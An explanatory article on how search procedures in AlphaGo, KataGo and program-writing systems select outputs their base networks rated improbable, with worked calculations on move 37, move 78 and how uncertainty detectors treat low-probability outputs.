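# When search selects outputs that the base model rated improbable: move 37, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and uncertainty detectors

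## What does it mean for a model to rate its own output improbable?

Some artificial intelligence systems pair a neural network that proposes outputs with a search procedure that tests the proposals and keeps the better ones. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose its moves this way. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two later DeepMind systems, use the same idea to write computer programs. A language model writes many candidates, a computer runs and scores them, and the best go back to the model as material for the next round. Such a system can select an output that its network alone would almost never have produced. The best-known example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee.

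Many detectors for "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce, treat a low probability as a warning sign. Whether they would flag a discovery as an error depends on what that probability measures.

### Proposal, search and evaluation

The network that proposes steps is called the *base policy*. Given a situation, it returns a probability for every possible next step. In Go, the situation is a board position and the steps are the legal moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses the notation p(a|s) for the probability of move a in position s. For language models, the base policy is called the *base model*. The situation is the text so far, and the next step is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole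 answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The *prior* of an output is the probability that the base policy gives it before any search. *Search* is any procedure that generates many candidates, scores them and puts more effort into those that score higher. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the candidates.

Suppose someone asks a language model to make 30 cents with as few coins as possible, from coins worth 25, 10 and 1. People tend to use the largest coin first, so a model trained on what people write might answer "one 25 and five 1s", which takes six coins, 90% of the time and "three 10s" only 2% of the time. (These probabilities are invented.) A search then draws 200 answers from the model and runs a short program on each to add up the total and count the coins. The chance that "three 10s" appears at least once is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and when it appears, the search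 returns it because it uses the fewest coins. The base model is unchanged and still gives that answer a probability of 2%.

The evaluator in this example checks exactly, so the count of three coins is *verified*. AlphaGo had no exact check for a single move in the middle of a game. It relied partly on a value network, a second network that Silver and colleagues trained to predict the winner from a position. A high score from such a learned evaluator is evidence, but it can be wrong.

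### Four quantities behind one number

People read a prior of 2% in at least four ways: as the chance that a human would produce the output, the chance that the model emits it, the chance that it is correct, or its value if the system chooses it. For "three 10s", these four quantities differ. The chance that a human would produce it is the share of people who would give that answer. The model emits it 2% of the time. It is certainly correct, since 30 can't be made with one or two of these coins. Its value, measured in coins saved over the usual answer, is three.

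A policy that learns by imitation estimates the chance that a human would play each move. Silver and colleagues took 30 million positions from an online Go server and trained their network to raise the probability of the move the human had played. If humans play move a in a share q(a) of games in some kind of position, and the network gives it probability p(a), training raises the average of log p(a) weighted by q(a). That average is highest when p(a) equals q(a) for every move. The formula doesn't include whether the move led to a win, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce the frequencies of human play, including bad habits.

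The real student was imperfect, and its highest-rated move matched the expert's in only 57.0% of the positions held back for testing. Its estimates for rare moves are also hard to check, because confirming a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of comparable positions.

Chess and Go programmers now build models specifically to imitate human players. Maia Chess is designed to play the move a human would play, even if it isn't the best one. The open-source Go program KataGo comes with a separate network trained on human games. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, it predicts the moves of players of different ranks and periods. So "the chance that a human would play it" depends on which humans are meant.

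A model trained to find good moves assigns different probabilities from one trained to predict human moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used the same network design for both tasks in *Chessformer*. Trained on human games, the network matched 57.1% of human moves. When they trained it instead on games that a chess engine had played against itself, it learned the spread of moves that the engine's search had favoured, so its probabilities meant something different. The two abilities also diverged during the training of ELF OpenGo, a Go program that learned only from its own games. According to Facebook AI (2019), its ability to predict professionals' moves levelled off in the first tenth of training, while its playing strength kept rising.

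The two quantities are still related, at least among strong players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) fed a human-move predictor's output and an engine's evaluations into a small third network as separate inputs. On fast games by players rated above 3000, the engine's evaluations helped raise the share of human moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. Very strong players calculate, so their choices depend partly on how good the moves are, and a prior learned from those choices carries some information about move quality.

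Of the four, the chance that the model emits an output is the most sensitive to settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution. If there are only two legal moves and one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, doubling the temperature raises it to about 1 in 100. Silver and colleagues applied a temperature to AlphaGo's move probabilities before the search used them as priors. For language models, the prompt matters as much. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) compares the bare fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with a question asking which word is most likely to come next. After the fragment, the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If "are" is the most common continuation, its probability after the question should be close to 1, because the model now has to give a single best answer.

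Wagner and Abend more broadly criticize treating the probability that a model produces an answer as the probability that the answer is correct. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, an accurate record of many tosses will be about 60% heads, but someone trying to predict the next toss should always guess heads. Similarly, if a tenth of people in a survey call the Earth flat, a model that samples answers at that rate will say the Earth is flat in about one conversation out of ten, but that is no reason to think there is a 10% chance that the Earth is flat.

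There is also good evidence that a model's probabilities can match how often it is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each of many trivia and mathematics questions, grouped them by meaning, and compared the size of the largest group with how often it was correct. The two agreed closely for models that had only been pretrained and that answered directly. When the largest group held 70% of the answers, it was correct about 70% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this agreement, known as calibration, to the standard pretraining objective. Later reinforcement learning often disrupts calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning can too.

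So Wagner and Abend overstate their case if they mean that emission probabilities are unrelated to whether an output is true. But the experiments tested the model's most common answer to questions with known solutions. An answer that takes extensive search to find is not the most common one, and good calibration on the most common answers doesn't show how often the rare ones are right.

Google has blurred the difference between the probability that a human would play move 37 and the probability that AlphaGo would. Just after the match, it gave the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". Google DeepMind's current *AlphaGo* page gives the same chance "of being used", which a reader could easily take to mean used by AlphaGo itself.

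### Surprisal, and why long texts always look improbable

Very small probabilities are awkward to compare, so researchers take logarithms. The *surprisal* of an output is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base 2 it is the bit. For a probability of 1 in 10,000:

- −ln(1/10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats
- −log₂(1/10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits

That is slightly more surprising than thirteen heads in a row from a fair coin. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

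Because this sum grows with length, almost any long text is improbable, even if none of its tokens is surprising. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9^200, about 7 in 10 billion. Its surprisal is 21 nats, more than twice that of a 1-in-10,000 move.

The usual remedy is *length normalisation*, which divides the total by the number of tokens. The dull answer then scores 0.105 nats per token. Many papers report the exponential of this average, called the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. Here it is 1.11.

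Averaging can hide a single very improbable step. Suppose a second answer has 200 tokens, of which 199 have a probability of 0.99 and one, at the decisive point, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its total is 11.2 nats and its average is 0.056 nats per token, each about half the figure for the dull answer. The answer with the improbable step therefore looks safer by both measures, because the dull answer's 200 mild surprises add up to more than one large one.

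Dividing by length does not remove the effect of length either. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured several uncertainty scores on translations, summaries and school mathematics. Whole-sequence probability made longer outputs look more uncertain. Perplexity, which is normalised by length, made them look less uncertain, even in translation, where quality hardly varied with length. Their correction fits a straight line of uncertainty against length and subtracts the line's prediction from each score. In school mathematics, longer answers were wrong more often, so there they add back the part of the trend that reflects this difference in quality.

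### Improbable wording and improbable ideas

Unlike a Go move, an idea can be worded in many ways, and a language model splits the idea's probability among them. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which share the probability of a single answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability, so the correct answer to a multiple-choice question can score lower than a wrong one because its synonyms take some of its probability.

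In multiple choice, synonyms can do only limited damage. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that they cannot change the winner if all the strings outside the list of options together hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. If one option has 55%, the next has 30% and everything else has 15%, the first wins however the 15% is reassigned. A model that writes freely has no such list, and there is no limit to the number of ways it can word an answer.

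Suppose a model is certain which program to write, and the program has six variables, each with five equally likely names. That makes 5^6, or 15,625, versions of the program, so each version has a probability below 1 in 10,000 even though the idea has a probability of 1. The probability of the idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. For short answers, researchers can approximate this sum by sampling many answers and grouping the equivalent ones, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. A long program has too many equivalents to list, and it is often hard to tell whether two programs do the same thing.

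A model may also rate a sentence improbable because its content is rare or because its form is faulty. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) treat a sentence's probability as the product of how likely its message is and how likely the writer is to express it correctly. They found that GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People seldom mention more than one moon. The probabilities alone would not have shown which sentence contained the mistake.

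### Improbable to the model, new to people

It remains to separate two things that the word "surprising" runs together. *Model-relative improbability* is a low probability under a stated model, with stated weights and a stated prompt. *Human-relative novelty* means that human experts did not know the result or did not expect it. Any combination can occur:

| | Familiar to people | New to people |
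|---|---|---|
| **Probable under the model** | "Paris", as the capital of France | The sum of two eight-digit numbers that nobody happens to have added before |
| **Improbable under the model** | "Yellow", as the colour of a banana | A good dish made from two ingredients that no cookbook combines |

The banana example comes from research that Wagner and Abend cite, which found that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. A direct question about the usual colour may well move "yellow" up a row, so the definition has to include the prompt. The sum shows how easy novelty can be to achieve.

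If a policy imitates experts, as AlphaGo's did, the moves it rates improbable are mostly moves that experts rarely play. A language model is trained on most of the public internet, and its probabilities depend on the prompt, so how probable an output is for the model and how rare it is among experts can't be inferred from each other. For example, a mathematical construction may be new to every mathematician and still be a probable output of the model.

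An *uncertainty detector* uses a model's probabilities, repeated samples, self-assessment or internal states to predict that an output is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice in which the user sets a threshold and the detector *flags*, or marks as doubtful, any output on the wrong side of it. A stricter system would *suppress* such outputs, either by discarding them or by preventing the search from testing them. If a detector used only signals from the base model, would it flag or even suppress correct results that search finds?

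In the coin example, a detector with a 5% threshold on the prior would catch "three 10s". If it only flags improbable answers, the user receives the best answer, verified, with a needless warning. If it suppresses them before the program counts the coins, the user gets a six-coin answer and doesn't learn that three coins are enough.

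## How did AlphaGo come to play a move it gave one chance in ten thousand?

AlphaGo played black against Lee Sedol in the second game of their match in Seoul on 10 March 2016. With move 36, Lee put a white stone at Q11 to stake out territory on the right side of the board. AlphaGo replied at P10 with move 37, a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's on the side nearer the centre. The move was odd because it was so far from the edge. Territory is easiest to surround in the corners and along the sides, and a black stone on the fifth line seemed to let Lee take everything between it and the edge.

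*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the week of the match, describes the reaction to move 37. The professional commentator Michael Redmond thought someone had relayed the move wrongly, and considered P7 more normal. The post's author thought it looked at first like a beginner's move. Lee left his chair while his clock was running, and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to answer. He lost the game at move 211.

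Accounts differ on how much the move mattered. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis calls it decisive, saying that about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The blog post, relying on an expert commentary, says that P10 did not win the game and that Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee told reporters that he had never felt he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). The move was probably good, since a KataGo analysis presented in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) plays the same point after one other exchange.

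### Where the number comes from

The figure of one in ten thousand was public within two days. In a long interview that opened the broadcast of game three, a member of the AlphaGo team explained how P10 had come about. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, in a comment on 12 March, cited this discussion for an "initial human probability" of 0.0001 for the move. A speaker in an online exhibit from Google Arts & Culture says that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance "of a player selecting that move".

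Both match Google's wording at the time, so although the phrase on DeepMind's current page is vaguer, the figure is best read as a prediction about what human players would do. It is probably rounded, since Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in game four.

None of these accounts gives the number of times the search visited P10, the value it assigned to the move, or the probabilities of the other legal moves. In September 2016, DeepMind released commentaries on all five games that included AlphaGo's real-time assessments (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*). *Game 5* (Fan, 2016), the commentary on the last game, puts AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning at 56% after move 26, 76% after move 80 and 92% at move 144. But each estimate is for the position as a whole, and explaining why a search preferred one move to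 another requires the numbers for both moves.

Silver and colleagues charted the value network's estimates, the averages from the search and each move's share of the simulations for one position from an informal game against Fan. They also showed the policy network's probabilities, but only those above 0.1%, so a prior of one in ten thousand would not have appeared.

The best available explanation of move 37 is a reconstruction. Because the algorithm is public, we can work out how a program of this kind gets from a prior of 0.0001 to playing the move.

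### What the networks had learned

The paper by Silver and colleagues came out in January 2016, about six weeks before the match, and describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan. That version's search used several separately trained parts.

The policy network trained to imitate human players supplied the priors. Its training positions came from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, and in about a third of those games one side had a handicap. So if this network produced the one-in-ten-thousand figure, it was estimating the chance that a strong player on that server would choose the move, which may differ from the chance that a professional would choose it in a widely watched match. AlphaGo also contained two cruder predictors of human moves, but this network was more accurate and therefore the natural source for such a number.

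Looking further ahead helped AlphaGo far more than predicting human moves slightly better. The version that matched 57.0% of expert moves was a larger network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, and it took 55 milliseconds per position. The network AlphaGo used against Fan matched 55.4% and took about 5 milliseconds. The slower network won 69% of the games when each network played its own top choice, but only 5% when each guided a search.

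Silver and colleagues then made a second policy network by copying the first and training the copy to win. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. After a day of training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The next step was to train the value network. In the first attempt, on complete human games, the network memorised results because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Training it instead on one position from each of 30 million newly generated games brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

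The way those games were generated is directly relevant to move 37. The human-imitating policy played the opening moves up to some random point. Then the program played one legal move at random, and the self-play policy finished the game. The position just after the random move went into the training set, labeled with the game's winner regardless of what a human would have thought of the move. Most random moves are bad, but the network learned from millions of positions that no sensible player would have reached. This training gave it at least some basis for judging a stone on an unusual point.

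The last part was a policy for *rollouts*, in which the program plays a position out to the end to determine the winner. It matched only 24.2% of expert moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds.

### How the search divides its attention

AlphaGo's *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It runs a very large number of simulations, each of which goes through four steps:

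1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score at each point until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Once a continuation has had enough visits (the threshold was around 40), the program adds the resulting position to the tree. The policy network gives each legal move there a prior.
3. **Evaluation.** The program rates the position at the edge of the tree in two ways, with the value network and with one rollout to the end of the game, and averages the two.
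4. **Backup.** It passes the rating back up the path and updates the visit count and average value of every move along it.

The score in the first step decides what the search looks at. For each move a, the tree stores its prior P(a), its number of visits N(a), and Q(a), the average rating of the simulations that went through it. Ratings run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a Q of 0.1 means a 55% chance of winning. The program follows the move with the largest value of

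Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

where "total visits" counts all the visits to moves from that position and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected. It is proportional to the prior, so at first the search mostly follows human habits. But each visit to a move enlarges the denominator and shrinks that move's bonus, and the Q term gradually takes over.

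When the time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest Q because a few lucky ratings can inflate the average of a rarely visited move. If the most visited move isn't the one with the highest Q, the program extends its search.

The search depends heavily on the prior. When simple pattern-based priors replaced the policy network, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,077, a gap at which the stronger program should win about 99% of games. DeepMind used priors from the network trained to imitate humans. The self-play network was the stronger player, but the search performed better with the human-imitating network's priors. The paper's explanation is that humans pick "a diverse beam of promising moves", while a policy trained to win concentrates on the single best one.

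The paper qualifies that explanation with "presumably" and reports no experiment to test it, but the guess is plausible. A prior of 95% on one move leaves the others with almost no bonus, so if that move is bad, the search wastes most of its effort on it. A prior helps the search by roughly identifying the twenty moves worth examining. P10 was far outside even that broader group.

### A worked example

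The numbers in this example are illustrative, not data from the match. The constant c is 5. The favourite move has a prior of 0.5 and a Q of 0.1, and it has received all the visits so far. Another move, still unvisited, starts with a Q of 0. How many visits does the favourite get before the search tries the other move?

If the favourite has had n visits, the newcomer's score is 5 · P · √n, since its own visit count is zero. The favourite's score is 0.1 + 2.5 · √n / (1 + n). The search switches as soon as the first expression exceeds the second:

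| Prior of the untried move | Visits to the favourite before its first try |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 66 |
| 0.001 | about 1,200 |
| 0.0001 | about 50,000 |

When the prior P is very small, the favourite's bonus hardly matters, and the wait is roughly (0.1 / 5P)². Dividing such a small prior by ten therefore makes the wait about a hundred times longer.

The wait is also shorter when a program of this kind is behind. If the favourite's Q is 0, meaning an even game, the move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 5,000 simulations. If the favourite's Q is −0.1, the first visit comes after only about 500, because an untried move's default value of 0 is then higher than the favourite's.

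At the speed reported for AlphaGo, 50,000 simulations would fit within a single turn, so a move with a prior of one in ten thousand could get its first visit. Okun, reporting on a 2017 talk by AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, says that the version that beat Lee examined 100,000 moves per second, looking about 50 moves deep. If each of those "moves" is a whole simulation, 50,000 simulations take half a second. If the figure counts every step along a 50-move line, the program ran about 2,000 simulations per second and needed 25 seconds. The clock times in Fan's commentary on game five imply that AlphaGo spent about 65 seconds on each of its first 24 moves, longer than either estimate.

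Now suppose the rare move is good, and every simulation through it returns 0.2, a 60% chance of winning. (Real ratings are much noisier, since half of each comes from a rollout that ends in a win or a loss.) After one visit, the rare move scores about 0.26 and the favourite 0.11, so the search visits the rare move again. Its bonus shrinks with each visit, but its score can't fall below 0.2. The favourite already has 50,000 visits, so its bonus is only about 0.01 and grows very slowly. Every further simulation therefore goes through the rare move. After another 50,000 or so, at about 100,000 in total, the rare move has more visits than the favourite, and AlphaGo would play it.

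The move's prior is still 0.0001 at that point, because the search doesn't change the probability the policy network assigned to it. The low prior delayed the first visit, but after that the ratings determined whether AlphaGo played it.

AlphaGo's choice of P10 is no evidence that its search found a large advantage in the move. In the example, the rare move would take over in the same way with a Q of 0.12, which is one percentage point more in winning chances than the favourite. Overcoming a low prior mainly takes more simulations, and AlphaGo had plenty. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support the claim in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post that works from the same paper, that the move "must have had a very high action value" to overcome such a low prior.

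Rollouts could also have contributed to the move's high value. The post argues that the value must have come from the value network because the rollout policy imitated humans, but a rollout starts after the unusual stone is on the board, and ordinary human-like moves from there can still lead to a win. The post also raises the concern that the search might never have tried the move, because its author found no guarantee in the paper that every legal move is tried. The selection rule partly answers this. An unvisited move's bonus grows without limit as the total number of visits rises, so every move with a prior above zero is eventually tried, though for some moves this would take far longer than the game clock allows.

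### Before or after the temperature?

The calculation used the quoted 0.0001 as the prior, but the search may have used a different number, because AlphaGo raised the policy network's probabilities to a power β and rescaled them to add up to 1 before storing them as priors. For the match against Fan, Silver and colleagues set β to 0.67 and c to 5.

Raising the network's move probabilities to a power below 1 flattens the distribution. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.5, four moves 0.1 each, twenty moves 0.005 each and one rare move 0.0001. Raised to the power 0.67, the 0.0001 becomes 0.0021. The results for all the moves add up to about 2.06, so after rescaling the rare move has a prior of 0.001, ten times its original probability. The most likely move drops from 0.5 to about 0.31. With these priors, the search first visits the rare move after about 900 simulations instead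 of 50,000.

The paper's formula uses β as an exponent, so the better-supported reading is that a value of 0.67 flattens the distribution, as a temperature of about 1.5 would in the usual convention. However, the paper calls β a "softmax temperature", and a temperature usually divides the log-probabilities. Under that convention, 0.67 would sharpen the distribution and lower the rare move's probability to about 2 in a million, and the search would need more than 80 million simulations before trying it.

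The public accounts don't say whether the number the team member quoted on the broadcast was the network's raw output or the flattened probability used in the search. The phrase "initial human probability" fits the raw output, since flattening makes the distribution a worse forecast of what people do. If so, the search worked with a prior nearer to one in a thousand, and finding the move was much less of a feat than the famous figure suggests. If the quoted number was already flattened, the network's raw estimate was lower still, perhaps a few in a million.

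A smaller ambiguity comes from the symmetry of the board. During the search, AlphaGo ran the policy network on each position in only one of its eight orientations, picked at random. The network could give P10 a different probability in each orientation, so the figure could come from a single orientation or be an average.

The settings may also have changed before Seoul. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which introduced the later program AlphaGo Zero, describes the version that beat Lee as similar in most ways to the published one, but lists several differences. Its policy and value networks were larger and trained for longer, and it ran on 48 TPUs, Google's specialised chips, which evaluated the networks faster. The earlier value network had learned from games played by the policy network alone, while the new one learned from fast games that the full AlphaGo program, including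 search, played against itself. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, so each new value network learned from the play of a stronger program.

That last change probably helped with moves like P10, because the games now contained moves that a search had picked, including some that human players would have passed over. Neither c nor β is on the list of differences, but a change in either would alter the waiting times above. Doubling c, for instance, would cut the wait for the rarest move from about 50,000 simulations to about 19,000.

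### Did AlphaGo doubt its own move?

AlphaGo's policy network predicts which moves people play, whether or not those moves win. The probability of 0.0001 it gave P10 means that strong players would hardly ever choose the move there, not that the move was almost certainly wrong. The reactions of Redmond and Lee suggest that the prediction was accurate.

The low probability can still be read partly as doubt about the move, because the search used a forecast of human play to decide which moves to examine first. DeepMind built in the assumption that moves humans avoid are usually not worth examining. That is true of most moves in most positions, which is why removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by about 800 points. The assumption was wrong for P10, and simulations corrected it.

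AlphaGo's chance of playing P10 was not 0.0001 either, because the program plays the move its search visited most instead of drawing from the policy's probabilities. Some randomness enters earlier, through the rollouts, the choice of board orientation and the timing of parallel simulations, so a second search from the same position could have ended differently. AlphaGo might choose P10 close to 100% of the time, but estimating the rate would require restoring the match version and running the search from that position many times.

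AlphaGo's closest equivalent to confidence in a move was its win rate after the search. Fan's commentary on game five shows how this number differs from human surprise. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, and Fan wondered whether the program had blundered again, as it had in game four. He then checked the data and found that the win rate had barely changed. By his account, AlphaGo really had been confused in game four. Signs of uncertainty about move 37 would be a low or falling win rate at that point in game two, and similar visit counts for P10 and a more ordinary move.

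## When does a low prior keep search from finding the best move?

On 13 March 2016, three days after playing move 37, AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol, who had found an equally improbable move. Lee had lost the first three games and was behind in the fourth when he played move 78, wedging a white stone between two black ones at L11. Demis Hassabis wrote for Google after the match that this move had the same one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played as move 37. AlphaGo answered at K10 and resigned about a hundred moves later.

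Such a low probability for one of Lee's moves is less surprising than it sounds. If 200 of the legal moves in a position each have a probability of 0.0001, a player will choose one of them 2% of the time. If a program neglects all such moves, its opponent will occasionally play one.

Commentators called the wedge brilliant, according to the match log in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, but it may not have been sound. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next day Redmond was convinced it didn't work. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, two players on a Go forum, Solomon and Kirby, thought L10 was a stronger reply than K10, though Solomon still considered the wedge Lee's best option. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) adds that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. So AlphaGo probably most needed to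 find the right reply to the wedge.

### What the low prior explains about move 78

AlphaGo applies its selection rule at every position in the tree, including those where the opponent is to move. In the earlier worked example, a move with a prior of 0.0001 got its first visit after about 50,000 simulations, counting only those that reached the position where the move is possible. If one simulation in ten reaches that position, the first visit takes about 500,000 simulations in total. So when AlphaGo was choosing its own moves before the wedge, it probably searched the wedge and what might follow very little or not at all.

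A plan that needs two improbable moves is even harder to find. Suppose a sacrifice has a low prior and works only if a second low-prior move follows it. The first simulations through the sacrifice will usually continue with ordinary moves and return poor ratings. Those ratings lower the sacrifice's average value, so the search rarely comes back to it and doesn't visit the resulting position enough times to try the second move.

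Once Lee had played the wedge, its prior no longer affected new simulations, because they all started from a board with the stone on it. But AlphaGo also kept the part of its tree that matched the moves played, so an expected reply came with simulations left over from earlier turns. A contributor to Solomon and Kirby's thread suggested that because AlphaGo had barely searched the wedge, it had almost nothing to reuse and read less deeply than usual. If half the tree normally survives from one turn to the next, an expected position ends up with about twice the simulations of a completely unexpected one (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... approaches 2). AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79, so it did not make up the difference.

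Halving the search seems too small a loss to explain what happened next. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the mistake came at move 79, when the value network's output was around 70%, and that the output "dived on move 87", as NPR (2016) reported. Between those moves AlphaGo searched several times with the wedge already on the board. Another contributor to the thread concluded that a longer search at move 79 would probably not have helped, which seems right. The low prior left AlphaGo unprepared for the wedge, but its estimate stayed too high afterwards because it evaluated positions badly or failed to search the right continuations.

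DeepMind's explanations fit this reading. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), David Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so the team could look for the fault. Silver calls such failures "delusions", meaning persistent holes in the program's evaluation. In AI Podcast's *AlphaZero and Self Play*, he traces them to the human training data, the search and the algorithm. In June 2016 Aja Huang, a member of the team, told a university audience in the Netherlands that the team had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after move 78. None of these accounts includes the prior or visit count of L10, which would show whether AlphaGo overlooked the better reply or examined it and misjudged it.

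### Why programs discard improbable moves anyway

Some programs go further than AlphaGo and never search improbable moves. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-Term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes darkforest, a family of Go programs built around a network trained to predict human moves. At each position, the program adds legal moves to a list, from most to least probable according to the network, until their probabilities total more than 0.8 or the list reaches a fixed maximum length. The search considers only these moves and chooses among them by win rate.

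Tian and Zhu varied the maximum. The strongest version of the program, with 1,000 simulations per move, won these shares of its games:

| Maximum moves per position | Against its own network without search | Against Pachi, an older Go program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62.8% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 99.2% |

A narrower search can look further ahead. With three candidates at each turn, there are 729 possible lines of six moves, so 1,000 simulations could in principle try every one. With twenty candidates, there are 8,000 lines of only three moves, too many for 1,000 simulations to cover. If the network's top three usually include a good move, searching deeper helps more than considering more candidates.

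But the first column of results makes pruning look better than it is, because the opponent was the same network. Its moves came from the top of the list that the search was using, so the program risked little by ignoring everything else. Tian and Zhu found that a maximum of two candidates did even better against the bare network but worse on the online server, where the program played people. Their online version used three candidates for the first 140 moves and five after that. It reached a stable 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, but they report that its shortlist sometimes left out the one local move that would save or kill a group of stones.

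The 0.8 rule alone prevents such a program from ever playing a move with a prior of 0.0001. For the move to get onto the list, the moves ranked above it must hold no more than 80% of the probability, which leaves at least 20% for this move and everything below it. None of those can have a prior above 0.0001, so there would have to be at least 2,000 of them, and a Go board has only 361 points. AlphaGo's rule only delays an improbable move, while Tian and Zhu's excludes it however many simulations are run. Text generators often apply a similar cut-off to improbable tokens.

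Win rates can hide this limitation because they average over whole games. Suppose the unpruned program wins 60% of its games, and pruning raises that to 66% in 98 games out of 100. In the other two, pruning removes the only winning move, and the program always loses. The pruned program still wins 64.7% overall, so a tournament would correctly show that pruning makes it stronger. Someone would have to test it on positions chosen because the best move is improbable to discover that it misses such moves.

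### Adding noise and forcing a second look

A self-taught program learns from its own searches, so a move that those searches never try could stay improbable forever. KataGo deals with this in two steps, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes in detail. The first, taken over from the earlier program AlphaZero, adds random noise to the priors at the root, the position where the program has to choose a move:

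P(a) = 0.75 · P_raw(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

Here P_raw(a) is the network's probability for move a, and η is a random set of probabilities over the legal moves. KataGo draws η from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03 · 361 / (number of legal moves). This value is so small that most moves get almost no noise and a few get a lot.

At the root, KataGo assigns an untried move the position's average value so far, so search needs as many visits before trying the move as it did for the even game in the earlier example. With a prior of 0.5 for the favourite and 0.0001 for the untried move, that is about 5,000 visits, roughly the ratio of the two priors. But KataGo's full searches during training had only 600 to 1,000 playouts (its term for simulations), so without noise they would never try the move.

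On an empty board, any given move receives a noise value η above 0.01 in about one search out of twenty. At exactly 0.01, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a new prior of 0.75 · 0.0001 + 0.25 · 0.01, or about 0.0026. The favourite's prior falls to about 0.375, and the search tries the rare move after roughly 145 visits. Over a hundred similar positions, the chance that the search tries it at least once is above 99%. KataGo's main training run included 4.2 million games. Both sides search in self-play, so the noise also affects each player's replies.

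One try may not be enough. In informal tests, Wu noticed that even when the noise had picked out a good move, the network's first evaluation of it could be negative, and the search then abandoned it. KataGo's second step is therefore to guarantee every root move that has had at least one playout a minimum number of them:

n_forced(a) = √(2 · P(a) · total playouts)

Until a move reaches this minimum, the program treats its selection score as infinite, so it keeps selecting the move. If noise has raised a move's prior to 0.05 in a search of 600 playouts, the formula gives √60, or about 7.7, so the move gets eight playouts. If all eight rate it 0.3 below the favourite on a scale from −1 to +1, the ordinary rule would have stopped after four. The four extra playouts give the search a chance to correct a low early estimate, for instance by reaching the follow-up that makes a sacrifice work.

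Most moves that noise promotes are bad, and forced playouts would teach the network to rate them too highly, because it learns to predict each move's share of the playouts. After each search, KataGo therefore removes forced playouts from the training data, but only as far as the ordinary selection rule allows. In the example, the bad move's count drops from eight to four. If the move had turned out well, it would have kept its playouts because of its high value. Training would then raise the move's prior in similar positions, and later searches would reach it even without noise.

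Forcing uses at most a few percent of playouts. In training runs of about two days, the version with forced playouts and the matching correction reached a rating of 1,329, against 1,276 without them. Wu estimates that a program without them needs about 1.25 times as much computation to reach the same level. So at these settings a little exploration also improves average strength, but the gain comes from training. KataGo turns the noise off in its fast self-play searches to play as well as possible, since random tries mostly waste time in a single game.

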